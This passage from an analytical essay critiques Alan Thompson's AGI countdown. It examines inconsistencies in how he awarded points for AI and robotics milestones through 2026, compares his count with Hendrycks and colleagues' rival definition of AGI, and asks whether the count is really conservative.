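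This reason fits the definition well, because average people learn new things every day without retraining from scratch. But Thompson's checklist has no row for this kind of learning, and Hope was a research model rather than something people could use. Thompson had been stricter in April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations. He filed that as an INFO entry and noted that the feature "doesn't retain every detail". He may have treated the two differently because ChatGPT only looked up old conversations, whereas Hope changed itself as it learned.

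### The unchanged count of July 2025

By mid-2025 Thompson no longer thought that AI lacked intelligence. In *The sky is delivering* (2025), he wrote that AI was "now superhuman", with the count at 94%. Two results the next month would probably have moved the count if they had come a year earlier.

xAI's Grok 4 scored 88.9% on GPQA, slightly more than o3, and 100% on that year's AIME, but Thompson was holding out for "average human-like capabilities" and left the count at 94%. OpenAI and Google then announced that unreleased models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The models had worked under the same conditions as the contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours with no tools or internet. The count again stayed at 94%, and this time he gave no reason.

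Thompson's reason for Grok 4 is good. The median human would not come close to a medal at the olympiad, so winning one does not bring a machine any closer to the median. But he did not apply this rule in 2024. He added a point in January for AlphaGeometry, which solved olympiad geometry problems, and another in July, when two DeepMind systems reached silver-medal level at the olympiad.

The rule would also have excluded o1 and o3, at least on the grounds he gave for them. He could plausibly reply that reasoning was still a weakness in 2024 but no longer one in July 2025. His checklist does not support that reply, because GPT-4 already has a tick in every cognitive row except truthfulness. By that measure, better reasoning could add almost nothing even before o1.

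Without the nine points for o1 and o3, the count would have ended 2025 at 87%. To be consistent, Thompson would also have had to withhold the single points for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two olympiad results of 2024 and Sakana's paper, which would have lowered the total to 82%. The count would then have reached 80% in April 2025, with the step for NEO, a robot working in a home.

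## The last points of 2026 and whether the count is conservative

The count rose from 96% at the start of 2026 to 99% in September. Thompson gave all three points for robots. The evidence for these points varies widely, and he justified the last one with a rule that is not in his definition of AGI.

### Three points for robots

The first point was for an agreement announced on 5 January, under which Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics would put Gemini Robotics models into Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid. Thompson told his subscribers that the partnership "ticked up my AGI countdown", from 96% to 97%, but the announcement itself gave no robot a new capability. Later that month, Figure showed Helix 02, a new version of its robot model, and described it as "full-body autonomy". That would have been a better reason for a point, but Thompson logged it without raising the count from 97%.

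He then held the count at 97% for more than six months, while several teams reported more than plans:

- In April, Physical Intelligence's π0.7 followed instructions for tasks it had not seen before. Thompson thought it had the fine motor skills to install a screw, "a large part" of the furniture test.
- In May, Genesis AI's GENE-26.5 cooked for four minutes, in a sequence of more than 20 steps that included cracking an egg with one hand. Each skill it demonstrated needed less than an hour of robot data.
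- In June, researchers at Berkeley, NVIDIA and Stanford presented T-Rex, which gives robot hands rapid feedback from touch. It succeeded 65% of the time across 12 tasks, such as moving eggs and screwing in light bulbs, while the best earlier method managed 35%.

All three are better evidence of physical ability than a partnership.

The rise to 98% has firmer support. On 30 July, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a whole humanoid, and Thompson credited the point to it. The log records that the robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but screwed one in only 36% of the time. It sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time, and picked up objects from a shelf 76.3% of the time but from the floor only 45.7%. Thompson noted that 36% was "below median human reliability" and left the furniture test open. This is one of the most careful entries in the log, because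 it compares the robot with the median human, the standard in his definition.

In September Thompson added no points for two results from language models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about physical and social situations, compared with 83.7% for a group of nine ordinary people. According to Thompson, this was the last public text-only benchmark on which average people had beaten the best models. The group was small, but the result bears directly on the comparison with the median human, and it deserved a point more than much of what he rewarded in 2024.

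The other was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC series. Thompson filed it as an INFO entry because the countdown "awaits progress on adaptive learning, embodied dexterity, and sensory grounding". He had applied the same rule to Grok 4 in 2025. But he had given o3 four points, partly for scoring 25.2% on FrontierMath.

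### Helix 2.5 and the coffee test

Later in September, Thompson raised the count to 99% for Figure's Helix 2.5 and declared the coffee test fulfilled. He reported a 56% success rate on tidying, folding towels and making beds. These tasks did not include making coffee, though they require some of the same abilities, such as finding and handling objects, and making a bed may well be harder. But Wozniak's test is useful because it names a specific task, so nobody has to judge whether another chore is equivalent.

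Two robots that did make coffee earned no points in the log. Figure's first humanoid learned to make it by watching people in January 2024, and NEO made it later that year.

Helix 2.5 also failed at nearly half of the chores, more often than an average adult would. Two months earlier, Thompson had kept the furniture test open because a robot was less reliable than the median human at one of the necessary motions, but he did not hold Helix 2.5 to that standard.

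In the same entry he says that the abilities AGI requires may be spread across different systems, although his definition refers to "a machine". He has always kept the log this way, crediting whichever system is best at a given task. This is a sensible way to track the progress of a whole field, but a much less convincing test of whether AGI has arrived. The woman in Thompson's example can manage a product, speak two languages and make coffee, and what she learns in one part of her life helps her in another. Separate systems lack this advantage unless someone connects them. If they need not be connected, one could also count a calculator's arithmetic and a chess computer's chess as abilities of "AI" and call the collection general.

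The checklist has moved in the same direction. Its early columns each name a model, or a robot paired with one, but the last two give only a year. Thompson gave Gato eight points as the first generalist agent, so he once valued having everything in one system.

He could reply that developers are already joining the parts. One of the Gemini Robotics 2 models plans long tasks, corrects mistakes and coordinates several robots, and a robot can also consult a language model over the internet. It would be fair to call such a combination one machine if someone tested it as one. Until someone does, 99% describes what AI systems can do collectively, and the figure for any single machine should be lower.

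### What the last 1% requires

Thompson has described the remaining gap in several ways. In September, before Helix 2.5, he listed embodiment, adaptive learning and sensory grounding. In an October entry, he wrote that only a single assembly demonstration remained. In a November entry, he wrote that temperature and texture were still unresolved.

The checklist on the same page contradicts the last two of these. It marks the furniture test as met in 2026, but the October entry implies that the count should be 100% once a robot passes that test, so either the count should already be 100% or the tick is premature. The checklist also marks touch as met from 2025 and defines it as detecting "temperature, texture, pressure", but the November entry lists two of those three as unfinished. The checklist has no tick for taste.

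It is also unclear whether Thompson still requires a breakthrough in adaptive learning, which means continuing to learn after training without losing earlier knowledge, before the count reaches 100%. In April he logged a method from ByteDance and Peking University that lets a language model adjust some of its weights while in use. He called it a stepping stone, short of the breakthrough "required to push the AGI countdown further". He also gave no points to the coding company Cursor, which was updating its model from users' reactions as often as every five hours. In August Generalist AI's GEN-1.5 learned physical tasks from one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with 59% success, and the count stayed at 98%. Thompson gave the next point for housework.

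Thompson's October decision that AI had met the truthfulness requirement did not move the count either. Taken literally, that row of the checklist requires AI never to hallucinate, which no language model is likely to achieve. In February 2025 he had recorded hallucination rates of 13% to 30% for five OpenAI systems on a test of facts about people. A better standard would be whether AI makes things up less often than an average person does. His decision may be right by that standard, but he would need to rewrite the row to match.

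Thompson has described the last point in so many ways that he could justify declaring AGI tomorrow or waiting for years. A single list of the remaining tests, with a success rate for each, would fix this.

### What "conservative" could mean

Thompson does not explain on the countdown page why he calls the count conservative. *The sky is massive* (Thompson, 2026) uses the phrase "conservative countdown to AGI" without comment, as does his December 2025 report. He may have given a reason in a video or a paid newsletter. Others have just repeated the word. When the count stood at 94%, the newsletter writer Dylan Curious told readers that it was conservative and that Thompson was a former OpenAI safety researcher, a job Thompson's biography does not list.

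The countdown page has one clue to what Thompson means by "conservative". He calls a reader's forecast of AGI in October 2026 "more conservative" than one for July 2025, so the word seems to mean a later date there. For the countdown itself, it could also mean that his definition is strict or that he is reluctant to add points.

### Is the definition strict?

Thompson's definition of AGI is strict about physical abilities but lenient about intellectual ones, as his separate tracking of artificial superintelligence (ASI) shows. In December 2025 he wrote that a model scoring above 50% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and above 90% on GPQA was probably "an ASI system". Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded both scores in February 2026. By June, Thompson was describing the leading models as "performing at expert human level across practically every field tested", which is very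 nearly his definition of ASI. His AGI count stayed at 97% throughout this period.

In January 2026 Thompson wrote that his ASI checklist would probably not move "until post-AGI", but he raised it four months later, before his countdown reached AGI. This order makes sense only because his definition of AGI requires a body, while his wording of ASI does not.

Several people he quotes had already said that AGI had been reached. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said so in October 2023, when the count was at about 55%. In March 2026, at 97%, the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote, "I invented the term, and I say we have achieved AGI", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, agreed a day later. Ali Ghodsi of the data company Databricks said the same in May. In August, with the count at 98%, the investor and programmer Paul Graham argued that anyone in 1980 would have called today's models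 AGI.

Thompson looks cautious next to these declarations. But the quotations he prints do not require a robot that can make coffee, so they are little evidence of whether his count is too low by his own definition. Huang and Ghodsi also run companies that profit from enthusiasm about AI. Thompson's own position is unclear, because he writes that many experts have "acknowledged" that AGI exists, which suggests he agrees with them, yet his count is still three points short of it.

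Outside criticism of the count seems to be mostly indirect. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI risks, rejected the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was AGI. She wrote that it could not yet run a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. She does not mention Thompson, but if she is right, AI still lacked ordinary mental abilities when his count was at 96% or 97%. Cotra finds the term AGI too vague to argue about much. She prefers to forecast when a population of AI systems could keep itself running and growing if every human died, and thinks AI will more likely than not have that ability within ten years.

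### A lower score from a rival definition

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, proposes the rival definition under which GPT-4 scores 27%. Its ten areas of cognition are worth ten points each and follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists use to classify mental abilities. Thompson gives their score for GPT-5 as 58% and compares it with the 88% on his own count for o3, which he considers a comparable model.

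That comparison is loose, because his 88% also includes points for robots and the 58% describes one model. Even so, his figures are 21 points higher for GPT-4 and 30 points higher for the later model. He makes four objections to the paper.

Thompson objects that the paper's standard is too high because AGI has always meant the level of the median human, but AGI has not always meant that. OpenAI's definition, which Cotra quotes, requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Thompson's own stricter wording requires a match with "any human". The paper's standard, a well-educated adult, is also far below his standard for ASI.

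Thompson's objection to CHC theory draws on his years in gifted education. He cites critics of the theory and quotes Kevin McGrew, one of the paper's authors, who regards general intelligence as "a statistical artifact". Thompson finds this a strange basis for a definition of *general* intelligence. The theory is open to dispute, but the scoring doesn't depend on resolving that dispute, since one can test memory and reasoning separately whether or not a single factor underlies them. Thompson's countdown has no underlying theory of intelligence, and his objection is hard to reconcile with his defence of embodiment, which relies on the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet, a test its designers built around CHC theory.

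Thompson also complains that the paper leaves out physical embodiment. His definition of AGI justifies the complaint, but the omission favours language models, so it cannot explain the lower scores.

Thompson's weakest objection is that having a long-time AI critic from New York University among its authors gives the paper an "intellectually dishonest bias". He doesn't identify any test or weight that this bias distorted. Dismissing his countdown because he sells a newsletter about AI progress would be an equally poor argument.

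The rival scores undermine the idea that Thompson's definition is strict about mental ability. Their scale ignores the body and still puts a leading model at 58%, so it requires far more mental ability than his does. The rival scores do not show that his are wrong, because the two scales measure different things.

### Is Thompson slow to add points?

Thompson's count has been conservative since the end of 2024. It rose from 48% with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 88% with o3 in December 2024, or about 1.9 points a month over 21 months. Over the next 21 months, to September 2026, it rose to 99%, or about 0.5 points a month.

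AI progress did not slow down with the count. Thompson wrote of the first half of 2026 that "Every metric is growing at once", yet the count rose by only one point, for the partnership. This was partly because he had turned his attention to robots, but also because he had few points left to give. At the earlier pace, the count would have reached 100% in about the middle of 2025, and he would have had to declare AGI well before any robot had passed his physical tests. Someone who gives points generously early on has to give them sparingly near the top of the scale, so the recent slowness is not much evidence of a cautious method. The points for the Atlas partnership and Helix 2.5 suggest that he still gives some too easily.

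### Is the date late?

In 2023, three readers used the log's milestones and percentages to estimate when the count would reach 100%, and one of them made two estimates. All four dates have now passed.

| Made in | Method | Date given for AGI | Count on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | GPT-4's estimate | 26 January 2025 | 88% |
| June 2023 | GPT-4's estimate | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| October 2023 | A reader's chart | July 2026 | 97%, then 98% |
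| July 2023 | Polynomial regression (fitting a curve) | October 2026 | 99% |

The count was still 97% in the newsletter Thompson sent on July 29, 2026, a day before the Gemini Robotics 2 announcement. GPT-4's two estimates show how sensitive such forecasts were to a few large steps. Between June and December 2023, the count rose from about 50% to the low sixties, and the predicted date moved forward by almost six months.

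The count has therefore risen more slowly than its early trend implied, though by October 2026 it was only one point short of the slowest forecast. It is conservative in the sense that it puts AGI later than the early figures suggested. But readers made these forecasts, and Thompson himself expected AGI sooner. At the end of 2024 he thought the agents and humanoids of 2025 would reveal AGI. *AI Researcher SHOCKING "Singularity in 2025 Prediction* (2025), a blog's summary of a video by the YouTuber Wes Roth, also reports that he predicted the singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI, could come in mid-2025. His count at the time was 94%.
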